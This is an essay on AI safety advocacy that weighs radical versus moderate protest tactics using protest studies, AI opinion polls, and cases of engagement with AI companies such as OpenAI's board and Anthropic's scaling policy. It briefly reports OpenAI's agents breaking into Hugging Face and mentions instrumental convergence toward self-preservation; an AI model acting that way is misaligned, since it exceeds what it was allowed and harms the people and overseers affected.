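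There is less evidence about who should deliver the warning. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly assigned 111 AI experts to read Stuart Russell, Bill Joy, Leopold Aschenbrenner or a baseline text from the magazine WIRED. The writers make different arguments, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the writer from the effect of the argument. It also had fewer than 30 people per text, so it could detect only large differences.

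The same survey suggests that moderates may be wrong to count on an expert audience to correct errors. Although 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. This is one of the basic arguments in AI safety, and someone who has never come across it is unlikely to notice when a speaker gets it wrong.

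No randomised study seems to have compared reactions to an AI blockade, an AI march and a request for safety testing. Such a study would not be hard to run. Researchers could describe a Stop AI sit-in to some people and a PauseAI march to others, then ask everyone how much they support METR. They could also vary whether the descriptions present the groups as one movement, and wait a month before asking some of the questions.

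### From a survey answer to a decision

Waiting a month before measuring reactions to protest matters because they can fade. Social Change Lab found in *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* that disruptive animal rights protests can harm attitudes to animals in the short term, but cautioned that its other research suggests this backlash does not last. A gain for moderates might disappear just as quickly. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* examined 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of the radical group Last Generation increased, support for the moderate group Fridays for Future rose in news articles and in comments at left-leaning outlets, but fell in comments at right-leaning ones. None of these patterns appeared over longer periods.

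People also have to act on their new opinions. Most of the experiments asked participants what they would be willing to do, and saying yes takes no effort. Espinosa and Treich's moderate text on meat, for instance, changed opinions but had no noticeable effect on behaviour.

People also need to have heard of a moderate group to come to prefer it. Simpson's participants learned about the peaceful group immediately after the violent one, but most voters who see a blockade on the news will never learn that METR exists.

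A company's executives are a different audience. They already know the testers, have money at stake, and may not care much whether the public finds METR slightly more likeable. As in the 2016 bargaining experiment, payoffs may matter more to them than how extreme anyone seems.

Legislators have more reason to care about public support. But they also need to know how strongly people feel, and they can't tell from a quarter-point rise on a seven-point scale whether anyone will change their vote over AI testing.

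## What happened in other movements

Surveys taken before and after a real protest are a useful check on the experiments, because people hear about the protest as they normally would, or not at all. The best-known example is about a British motorway protest.

### The M25 blockade

In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for five days. Its members climbed gantries over the road to demand an end to new oil and gas projects. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and used the polling company YouGov to survey a representative sample of 1,741 British adults just before the protests. It surveyed the same people again afterwards, and 1,415 responded.

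The survey asked about two environmental groups, Just Stop Oil and the much more conventional Friends of the Earth, and about climate policies, including ending new oil and gas licences and funding home insulation (*Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*).

| Average score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of Just Stop Oil | 2.71 | 2.92 |
| Identification with Friends of the Earth | 3.98 | 4.06 |
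| Support for Friends of the Earth | 4.35 | 4.41 |
| Support for climate policies | 4.28 | 4.49 |

The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. That rise could have many causes, so Social Change Lab relied on the finding that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more also tended to warm more to Friends of the Earth. This link was unlikely to be due to chance.

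The link between awareness and support was weak, though. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points of extra support, and awareness rose by only 0.21 points on average. Even if the link were entirely causal, it would explain about a third of the rise in average support.

The link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for the more moderate group may not be causal, because the study had no control group and COP27, that year's United Nations climate conference, was in the news for most of the same fortnight. Social Change Lab replied that if the conference explained everything, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil might also have become more supportive of climate policies, and they did not. This is reasonable, but someone who began following climate news that week could have heard more about both groups. Someone who likes to seem well informed might also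 claim to know Just Stop Oil and approve of the more moderate group. Social Change Lab acknowledged that asking about the two groups together may have sharpened the contrast between them. Polling a second sample twice during a quiet fortnight would at least have shown how much such answers change without a blockade or a major conference.

Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil had no detectable effect on support for the policies that both it and Friends of the Earth wanted. If anything, people who were already cool towards Friends of the Earth became slightly less supportive of those policies. The French experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, was more discouraging still because it found no gain even for the moderate group.

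The blockaders also faced legal consequences. In *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (Waging Nonviolence, 2022), the head of Social Change Lab blamed earlier disruption by Extinction Rebellion and Insulate Britain for a new policing law with higher penalties for peaceful protesters. Two of the M25 climbers later received suspended prison sentences under that law. When Just Stop Oil reported the sentences, it pointed out that its demand had since become government policy, though the government may have adopted it for reasons unrelated to the blockade.

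The study is relevant to how AI campaigns might affect the public, but it did not measure access. Both groups in it were well known. About 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and half the country already supported Friends of the Earth. METR has no comparable public following that a blockade could enlarge.

### Money for the civil rights movement

Haines studied donations, which cost people money, unlike survey answers. He ranked seven American civil rights organisations from moderate to radical. The National Urban League, which worked on jobs, training and housing, was at the moderate end, followed by the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). The Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) were at the radical end. He then traced the money each received from outside donors between 1952 and 1970.

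Outside funding for civil rights groups grew to roughly five to seven times its initial level around the peak of direct action in the early 1960s, according to Waging Nonviolence, and more of the new money went to moderates than to radicals. After 1965, the income of SNCC and CORE generally fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' funding, contrary to the popular belief that they had provoked a white backlash against the whole movement.

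Haines's data were poor. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, noted that 46% of the outside income was estimated or missing. Haines also argued that the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims made moderates more acceptable, but his income figures include neither group.

Press reports from the time show donations shifting as he described. In 1966 JTA's *Militant Negro Groups Lose Jewish Support; Charged with Anti-Semitism* summarised a New York Times survey. Donations to Martin Luther King's organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, had fallen from $1.5 million in 1965 to under $1 million. SNCC was getting 40% to 45% less than usual, while the NAACP reported a new peak.

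But some of this money came from donors who moved it from radical groups to moderate ones, which helped the moderate groups but left the movement with no more money than before. One prominent Jewish philanthropist told the Times that he had switched his support to the Urban League and another moderate fund. Many donors were also reacting to a particular scandal, in which a local CORE official said that Hitler had not killed enough Jews.

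The Ford Foundation, then the largest in the world, is a clearer case of new money. Grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5% of its domestic spending in 1965 to 40% in 1970, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The Urban League received by far the most, just over $4 million a year by the end of that period. After the riots of 1967, staff wanted to strengthen the movement's moderates against its extremes, as Haines's theory predicts. But Ford also had other reasons to spend more. One of its officers had argued in 1965 that the foundation should help put the new Civil Rights Act into practice, and in 1966 it gained a president who called racial equality the country's most urgent domestic concern. The radicals probably caused some of the increase, but nobody can say how much.

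Money is also a doubtful measure of success. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) criticizes Haines for treating a means as the goal. A donor may also change a movement's goal. *The Price of Civil Rights* (Francis, 2019) argues that the Garland Fund, the NAACP's biggest funder in an earlier period, helped shift the NAACP's attention from lynching to education. This is co-optation by a donor rather than by the institution under pressure. AI testing groups could face the same problem if protests led foundations to give them more money.

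Haines also pointed to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which granted things the NAACP and the Urban League had long demanded and which Congress passed in the middle of a racial crisis. He took this as a sign that officials who had to choose between radical and moderate demands chose the moderate ones. It is at least as likely that the laws passed because peaceful marches persuaded people. Chenoweth and Schock cite work by the political scientist Omar Wasow, who found that counties near nonviolent protests in the 1960s and 1970s voted more Democratic and counties near violent ones more Republican.

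Civil rights leaders thought about access in ways that AI moderates would recognise. According to Time's *The Big Five in Civil Rights*, Whitney Young refused to let demonstrators use the Urban League's name, because somebody had to "sit in on the strategy conferences and plot a course". The NAACP's Roy Wilkins complained that other groups got the publicity while his paid the bills. But he had recently gone to Mississippi and deliberately got arrested at a demonstration, so even the moderates didn't always think that access required them to avoid protesting.

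### Campaigns with and without an armed wing

Chenoweth and Schock tried to look beyond single cases. They took 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence, and checked whether an armed group had been fighting at the same time. They counted a campaign as a success only if it achieved all its goals within a year of its peak and had made a real difference to the outcome.

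Chenoweth and Schock found that, overall, the presence of an armed group had no significant effect on whether nonviolent campaigns succeeded. However, campaigns alongside armed groups attracted fewer participants, and participation was the best predictor of success, according to the War Prevention Initiative's summary of the study. Armed groups that grew out of a campaign appeared to lower its chances of success. Chenoweth and Schock concluded that large nonviolent campaigns often succeed even when armed groups are active alongside them, but that those groups are seldom the reason.

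The case studies suggest that the near-zero average hides large effects that cancel out. Violence seems to have done serious harm to the Burmese uprising of 1988 and the South African campaign of the 1950s, but it both helped and hurt in the Philippines in the 1980s and in South Africa's later struggle against apartheid. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because people may be more likely to take up arms against a brutal government, which is also harder to defeat and deters more people from protesting. Statistical adjustments can only partly correct for this.

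The study is good evidence against the idea that violence would help moderates in AI safety. It is much less informative about Stop AI, which blocks doors but does not carry weapons, or about a company deciding whether to let in outside testers.

*Harmony in Discord* (Rooney, 2024) summarises the political scientist Devashree Gupta's theory of when a radical flank helps a movement. The movement must contain distinct groups, and the people under pressure must be able to tell them apart. The outcome then depends on whether the moderates can separate themselves from the radicals, how vulnerable the target is, and how much it would have to give up. AI safety has many distinct groups, but it is much less certain that legislators can tell them apart or that the companies feel vulnerable. The companies could agree to more testing without giving up much, but not to a pause.

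### Cage-free eggs

Elmore's expectation that pressure would make companies cooperative came from animal welfare, where the campaigns against keeping laying hens in cages are the usual success story. They mostly put pressure on the restaurant chains, food manufacturers and supermarkets that buy eggs, and only indirectly on farmers. A typical campaign goes like this:

1. Campaigners write to a company privately and ask it to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date.
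2. If the company stalls, they tell it that they will campaign against it, and when.
3. If it still refuses, they picket its branches, buy advertisements, collect signatures and telephone its executives. They usually concentrate on one company at a time, so that it suffers while its competitors do not.
4. The company publishes a pledge with a deadline, and the campaign stops.
5. Campaigners track whether it keeps the pledge, publish the results, and go back to those that fall behind.

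McDonald's, which was using about two billion eggs a year in the United States, pledged in 2015 to go cage-free within ten years and announced in early 2024 that it had done so. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, counted about nine in ten of the cage-free pledges due by 2023 as fulfilled. The share of American laying hens living outside cages rose from less than a tenth in the mid-2010s to about two fifths in 2024. Campaigners can't claim all of that increase, because California, Massachusetts and several other states passed laws against selling eggs from caged hens.

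Unlike the M25 study, this case directly concerns campaigners' access to companies. The campaigners ask for a meeting first, and a company is more likely to agree if it has seen what happened to the last one that refused. Their threat is credible only if they carry it out when a company refuses and call it off when the company gives in, which is the condition Baron and Diermeier identified.

Some parts of the method suit AI fairly well. A company can meet a demand for outside testing by a deadline, and PauseAI's protest over Google DeepMind's broken testing commitments was much like the last step on the list. But a promise of "adequate" safety testing is harder to check than whether a hen is in a cage, because the company can largely decide for itself what "adequate" means. Campaigners would need a far more precise pledge to track whether the company was keeping it.

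AI companies are also less vulnerable to consumer pressure. A customer who gives up one chatbot will probably switch to another, and a company whose investors are paying for future models can withstand lost sales for longer than a restaurant can. Campaigners might achieve more by persuading the banks, hospitals and government departments that buy AI to insist on outside testing before they sign a contract.

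Competitors matter less in cage-free egg campaigns than in AI campaigns, because a chain that goes cage-free improves the lives of its suppliers' hens whatever other chains do. AI campaigners do have an advantage when they ask for testing, because some heads of AI companies have publicly agreed that the technology could be catastrophic, so both sides can start from a shared premise. But such a company can also point to the safety work it already does and ask to be left alone.

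The most important difference is the size of the demand. McDonald's agreed to buy slightly more expensive eggs, but nobody got it to stop selling eggs. The campaigns are encouraging for people who want AI companies to improve testing and monitoring, but they provide very little support for the idea that the same methods could get a company to pause development.

### How Europe stopped genetically modified crops

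Campaigners who want a pause have a better precedent in Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops. Activists began questioning the crops' safety in the 1980s, when most Europeans had never heard of them and governments had hardly any rules about them. By the end of the 1990s, the European Union had stopped approving new ones.

Public opinion changed first. The first genetically modified (GM) crops reached Europe in 1996, during the mad cow disease crisis, and early the next year scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. The crisis and the cloning both made people uneasy about what scientists and farmers were doing to animals and food, though neither had anything to do with GM food. Newspaper coverage became more hostile, and campaigners stepped up their protests. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33%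 to 51% in Britain.

From 1997 several countries banned GM crops that the European Union had already approved. In 1998 and 1999 campaigners got the major supermarkets to remove GM ingredients from their products. In June 1999 five governments declared that they would block any new approvals, which led to a de facto moratorium that lasted into the early 2000s. Biotechnology companies now faced rules that varied by country, so they had a reason to accept stricter rules for the whole of Europe.

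The protesters against GM food did this without enormous crowds. Small groups got plenty of coverage by occupying the seed company Monsanto's headquarters in superhero costumes, or by undressing at a world food summit. They also didn't need most experts to agree with them, and scientific bodies have generally found approved GM foods as safe as other food. A campaign can therefore have great public impact with little credibility among specialists, and policy may not follow the better argument.

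Several of these conditions also apply to AI protests. Much of the public was already worried before the marches began, small protests attract reporters, and the coalition now forming among artists, unions and religious groups looks a little like the European alliance of environmentalists, consumer groups, churches and farmers. The AI industry has also produced alarming events, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which are much more closely related to the campaigners' warnings than the cloning of Dolly the sheep was to genetically modified maize.

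Other conditions that helped the European campaign against GM food are missing for AI. Green parties sat in several European governments and could act from inside them, while AI campaigners have won over individual legislators but have no such party. Shoppers noticed almost no benefit from GM food, whereas many people use AI every day and like it. Campaigners can answer that a pause on new models would let people keep the ones they have, but they would have to explain this, while supermarkets didn't have to explain dropping GM food. The AI industry is also much richer. Monsanto's market value was a little over $25 billion, a small fraction of what the leading AI companies are worth today.

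International rivalry is the most serious obstacle. A European country could keep GM crops out of its own fields and shops without anyone else's permission, and that gave its citizens what they wanted. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled against the moratorium in 2006, but Europe risked only a trade dispute. A country that stops training powerful AI is still exposed to whatever other countries build, and its government will fear falling behind them militarily. The comparison works better for the United States than for other countries, because American control over advanced chips might let it enforce a temporary pause beyond its own companies. It works poorly for Britain or Australia, where PauseAI has some of its more active branches.

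### Choosing the cases

Both of these analogies are to movements that succeeded, which is largely why campaigners know about them. Waging Nonviolence similarly points out that more than 60% of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of Martin Luther King in 1966, and that the suffragettes and the gay rights campaigner Peter Tatchell were hated before they were admired. But many other hated campaigners are now mostly forgotten, and one would have to count them too to learn whether being hated is a good sign.

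American campaigners opposed the same GM seeds from the same companies as European campaigners did, and mostly lost. By 2018 farmers were growing GM crops on more than 70 million hectares in the United States and only about 0.1 million in the European Union. The contrast suggests that costumes and supermarket pickets were not enough to stop a profitable technology. It probably also helped that European governments could each act alone and that some of them had Green ministers.

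Researchers who choose cases more systematically tend to find less encouraging results for radical flanks. The sociologist William Gamson randomly sampled 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945. According to Chenoweth and Schock, he found that a more militant group in the same field did not make the less militant ones more likely to succeed.

Large lawful protests do somewhat better. Waging Nonviolence describes a study of 20 years of protest and legislation in Belgium, which found that big demonstrations made new laws more likely. The study covered 25 issues, so it didn't count only the famous victories. But Belgium could pass most of those laws without first persuading a rival country to pass them too.

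## Polls, surveys and membership figures on AI

Polls have shown since 2023 that people want AI to slow down, so politicians don't need a protest to learn this. Most Americans want more regulation, and most also endorse a pause if asked about it directly. It is much less clear that they care enough to change their votes, or that campaigners persuaded them.

### Regulation, a pause and a ban

YouGov (2026) asked American adults whether AI should be more regulated, less regulated or left as it is, and three quarters wanted more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that about two thirds think the government has done too little to regulate AI.

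Polls on a pause or a ban mostly come from organisations with a stake in the answer. The Future of Life Institute, which was behind the 2023 open letter, published one in October 2025, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*. In September 2026 the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported the results in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, compared a ban with milder options in *The AI Safety Majority*, and its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes the sample.

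| Poll | Sample and date | What people chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 1,099 adults, 31 March to 2 April 2026 | AI should be "much more regulated" or "somewhat more regulated" | 48% and 27% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 people, June to July 2026 | The government has done "too little" | 68% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% |
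| Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | Support or oppose the Sanders and Casar bill | 68% to 25% |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10 to 11 June 2026 | Mandatory standards or an outright ban | 66% to 21% |

The same voter could easily give both answers in the last two rows, even though they look contradictory. Someone who can only accept or reject a bill may accept it because it is better than nothing, but most people take a middle option when there is one. The AI Policy Institute showed this with a question about a local data centre. Support for a ban was 57% when the alternative was a data centre under no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative came with safeguards.

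The Sanders and Casar question also combined two demands, so a voter who liked the temporary pause but doubted the permanent ban had to accept or reject both. The Future of Life Institute's poll, which separated them better, found that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that this included 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it once someone had confirmed that it was controllable and safe. Stop AI can therefore claim the agreement of at most about three in ten Americans, while PauseAI can claim nearly two thirds.

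Even that may be an overstatement. Before answering, respondents read that many researchers expect superhuman AI to follow quickly once AI matches human experts, and that critics warn of extreme risks. They could also support several approaches at once. In the full results, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents who work in AI or machine learning supported heavily regulated development more than any other approach, yet 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both.

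Adding detail to a poll question does not always change support for slowing AI down. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute asked people whether they would rather slow AI down or speed it up, using a short and a longer version of the question. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 72% chose slowing down in both versions, while the share who chose speeding up rose from 8% in the short version to 15% in the longer one.

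Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 8 in 10 registered voters in December 2025 preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. But careful development is easy to support and doesn't mean a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, found that people wanted to slow AI down, that very few wanted to stop it altogether, and that most thought America had to develop it faster than China. A pause by America alone would force people who want both to choose between slowing AI down and staying ahead of China. A treaty might not, which gives PauseAI and MIRI one reason to want pollsters to ask about treaties.

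The polling doesn't fully support the moderates' strategy either. The AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred mandatory safety review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Moderates who ask companies to act voluntarily are seeking something milder than most voters say they want. A law that made outside testing compulsory would come closest to the majority view.

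### How much voters care

Broad but weak support gives campaigners little leverage. A legislator who ignores a mild preference held by 68% of voters may lose fewer votes than one who angers a determined 5%.

*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents could rate every goal on the list this highly, and they did not have to weigh AI against prices or health care. Campaigners would learn more from a poll that asked voters to name the issues that decide their vote.

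Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) described a poll of 2,257 likely voters that the campaign group Demand Progress published in December 2025. In it, 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents said they would be less likely to support a Democrat in Congress who favoured stopping states from regulating AI. This may overstate campaigners' leverage, because voters often say this about whatever issue the pollster has just raised. When YouGov asked a few months later whether the federal government should block state AI laws, 30% were not sure.

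Extinction also worries people less than other dangers do. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). One in three is still a remarkable share, but most of these people presumably did nothing about the risk, so their answer can't mean quite what it would coming from Yudkowsky.

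The Associated Press poll found that few people think either party handles AI better, so voters who do care about the issue have no obvious party to reward, and neither party has much to lose yet by doing nothing. This is good news for Elmore, who feared that AI would become a partisan issue, though about three quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans think it is developing too fast.

### Whom people trust

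Reported trust in AI companies depends heavily on the question asked. In the Demand Progress poll, 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety". Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025), based on a survey of 2,036 people a few months earlier, found that 50% trusted technology companies to govern AI. The Pew Research Center's result, reported by The Next Web (2026), was in between, with 59% having little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly.

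Trust in the government is no higher. Fathom found that 35% trusted it to govern AI well, and 67% in the Pew survey had little or no confidence that it could regulate AI effectively. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts Americans' trust in their own government to regulate AI at 31%, the lowest of any country in the comparison, where the average was 54%. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) found similar doubts in May. This is a problem for campaigners, who have to persuade people that a government they distrust can enforce a pause.

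Researchers are widely trusted on AI's risks, which is different from being trusted to govern AI. The Future of Life Institute found that 69% of adults would most trust guidance on AI safety from sources that included university researchers, researchers at non-profits or international bodies. One in five trusted nobody, rising to 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects. The people who should be the easiest for campaigners to recruit are therefore also more likely to distrust anyone offering guidance. CARMA, a media analysis firm, likewise found that academics were the most trusted source of information on AI. Chief executives were among the least trusted, but made up almost half of the commentators in news coverage.

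There is much less evidence about activists. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asked whom people trust to use AI responsibly and listed sixteen kinds of people and institutions, including Hollywood and the respondent's own friends, but no campaign groups. "Researchers at non-profits" probably covers METR and Redwood but not someone handing out PauseAI leaflets.

These figures suggest a disadvantage of working with AI companies that moderates rarely mention. A safety researcher who moves from a non-profit to an AI company joins a group that the public trusts less, even if the researcher is just as honest as before. The public might make an exception for someone who criticises their employer or has just resigned, but the polls group everyone at a company together.

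### What people join

Joining a group takes more effort than answering a survey. According to figures from PauseAI that the Guardian published in autumn 2026, the group's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. They reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Formosa Deportiva republished the Guardian article, and srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* credits the same numbers to the Guardian.

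The 681 seem to have joined because of the news, but some may have joined because of a march, since PauseAI also organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the week of Coxon's warning. The best check would be weeks with a march and no alarming news, such as the week of the London march in February. If sign-ups stayed near 50 then, the news probably prompted most of the September sign-ups. PauseAI could settle much of this by publishing its weekly totals.

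But people can join a mailing list in response to news only if somebody has already set one up. Frightened people who searched for something to do that week found PauseAI because volunteers had spent three years building it. This supports da Rui and Fournes's view that a movement should exist before a shock arrives, although they had in mind a shock large enough to produce a treaty.

Signing up also doesn't make someone a dependable volunteer. In the same month as PauseAI's record week, a march in San Francisco drew only dozens of people. Pull the Plug had about 300 members in its first year. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old countryside charity, said its supporter list had grown from 400 to 4,000 as it campaigned over data centres. Developers plan at least 21 of them in Scotland. People may be more likely to join a campaign about construction near them than one about superintelligence.

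### Did protests change public opinion?

Most of the public's unease existed before the protests grew. In September 2023, when AI protests were new and tiny, 63% of voters told YouGov that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. The Data for Progress poll that found 68% support for the Sanders and Casar bill came out the day after Coxon resigned, so the pollster had almost certainly finished most of its interviews before his warning.

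The clearest long-term trend comes from a question that Research!America, a group that promotes medical research, repeated between 2020 and 2026. Respondents chose between a statement about AI's potential to improve life and one about risks such as job loss and loss of privacy. *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026) reports that the share choosing the risks rose from about 33% to 49%. The examples of risks did not include extinction, and neither the question nor the timing of the rise gives any particular reason to credit campaigns for a pause.

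Opinion about the pace of AI is harder to track. The 2023 AIMS survey implies that about 49% of people thought AI was developing too fast. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that an Economist and YouGov poll put this at 71% in May 2026. The Associated Press poll published that October put it at 64%. The drop between May and October probably reflects differences in method rather than a calmer public, since that summer AI agents attacked a company and an Anthropic researcher predicted disaster. Method also affects the comparison with 2023, when 19% were uncertain, whereas almost everyone in the Associated Press poll picked an answer. Excluding those who were uncertain raises the 2023 figure to about 60%, which is close to 64%.

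Annenberg asked its question twice in 2026 with the same wording. The share saying "too little" rose from 65% in February and March to 68% in June and July, a change small enough to be chance. Most of the second round took place before the public knew about Hugging Face, so a third round in the autumn would be more informative.

The summer's events most likely turned some already worried people into volunteers without greatly changing how many people were worried. Protests may have helped by giving reporters something to film, but these polls don't isolate their effect.

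### What researchers and policy specialists think

AI researchers are more divided than the public. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that work on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority. Their views were therefore much closer to what moderates ask for than to support for a pause.

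People who work on AI safety also disagree about strategy. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked what mistakes the field had made, some named advocacy for an unhelpful pause and putting people off with weird or extreme views. Others named support for the leading AI companies, which they thought had fuelled the race. When asked how the field might have prevented a catastrophe, interviewees most often named technical solutions, a safety mindset among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a better basic science of AI, but not mass campaigning.

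Several people criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so the sample lacks the view most favourable to a halt. The interviews also took place before most of the protests and before the incidents of 2026, and some of the 17 interviewees may well have changed their minds.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy specialists about how industry influences regulation in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, and ten mentioned academic capture, in which industry influences the researchers whom officials might otherwise rely on for independent advice. Seven mentioned officials deferring to companies because of the companies' status.

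The last two resemble co-optation, and they give campaigners a reason to distrust experts who depend on the companies. They also make public trust in university researchers look less secure, since industry funds some of the researchers' work. These are specialists' impressions, though, and 17 interviews can't measure how often a company changed a law.

### From public opinion to a company's decision

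Polls are a poor guide to why an AI company acts. Support for slowing down AI has been high since at least 2023, but companies have kept building larger models. If one of them slows down in a particular month, public support can't by itself explain the timing if it was much the same the month before.

The companies don't seem to lose many customers over these opinions, so an executive would not learn of them from sales figures. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of heavy AI users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, not far below the 71% of people who didn't use it at all.

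Public opinion could still influence the company through legislators who fear their voters, or through engineers whose friends disapprove of their work. Testing this would require internal documents or candid accounts from people involved in the company's decisions, and a period in which opinion changed while little else did. In the autumn of 2026, the break-in, the resignation, the marches and the new polls came within about three months of one another, so a company that grew more cautious might have been frightened by what its own agents had done rather than by public opinion.

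## What engagement with AI companies has produced

Grant write-ups, company policies and evaluators' reports are more direct evidence of influence than polls because they record what people asked of a company and what it agreed to. They are less useful for judging what the company would have done anyway.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit little more than a year old. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its work on safety and governance with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) said the case for the grant rested more on this partnership than on what the money would buy. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage policy analysis and alignment research.

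Open Philanthropy said it would later ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, but outsiders still can't tell whether it had. One participant in a later discussion of the grant said that Karnofsky had made room for safety concerns and encouraged other leaders to think about them, but that it is hard to establish any one director's influence on a board. OpenAI published important alignment research in those years, but Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who led much of it, already worked there when Open Philanthropy made the grant.

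The grant's main drawback was that it lent OpenAI legitimacy. Hoffman (2017) calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He thought OpenAI's real gain was a safety funder's endorsement of it as a safety project. The two organisations were also unusually close. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also disclosed that OpenAI's staff had reviewed the grant write-up before publication.

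Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis and other former OpenAI staff launched Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year.

### The board crisis and the departures that followed

Toner was one of four directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. They had the formal power to do so because they governed the non-profit that controlled OpenAI's business. But nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and two of the other directors lost their seats.

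A law firm that later reviewed the events concluded that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so the episode did not directly test whether a board can enforce safety. Still, if a board with full legal authority could not remove an executive whom staff and investors wanted to keep, a single director appointed through a grant could hardly have stopped the company from doing something profitable.

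OpenAI's safety staff had less power than the board. In July 2023 the company had set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. AI companies' computing power was growing several-fold each year, so a fifth of the 2023 total would soon be a small share. In May 2024 both leaders resigned. Leike said that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team.

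In Shlegeris's hypothetical, ten people keep their place at a careless company by asking for little. OpenAI's superalignment team had senior leaders and a public promise of resources, but it still couldn't keep its place. The effort was not wasted, though, because the team's research is still available and Leike went on to lead similar work at Anthropic.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, described the basic components of what it called responsible scaling policies (METR, *Updates*, 2026). A company with such a policy decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, tests for them, and commits to having certain safeguards ready before going further. Anthropic published the first such policy that month.

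Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, for example, covered models that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or deployment until they were. This promise was easy to make in 2023, when the company's models were far from the higher levels.

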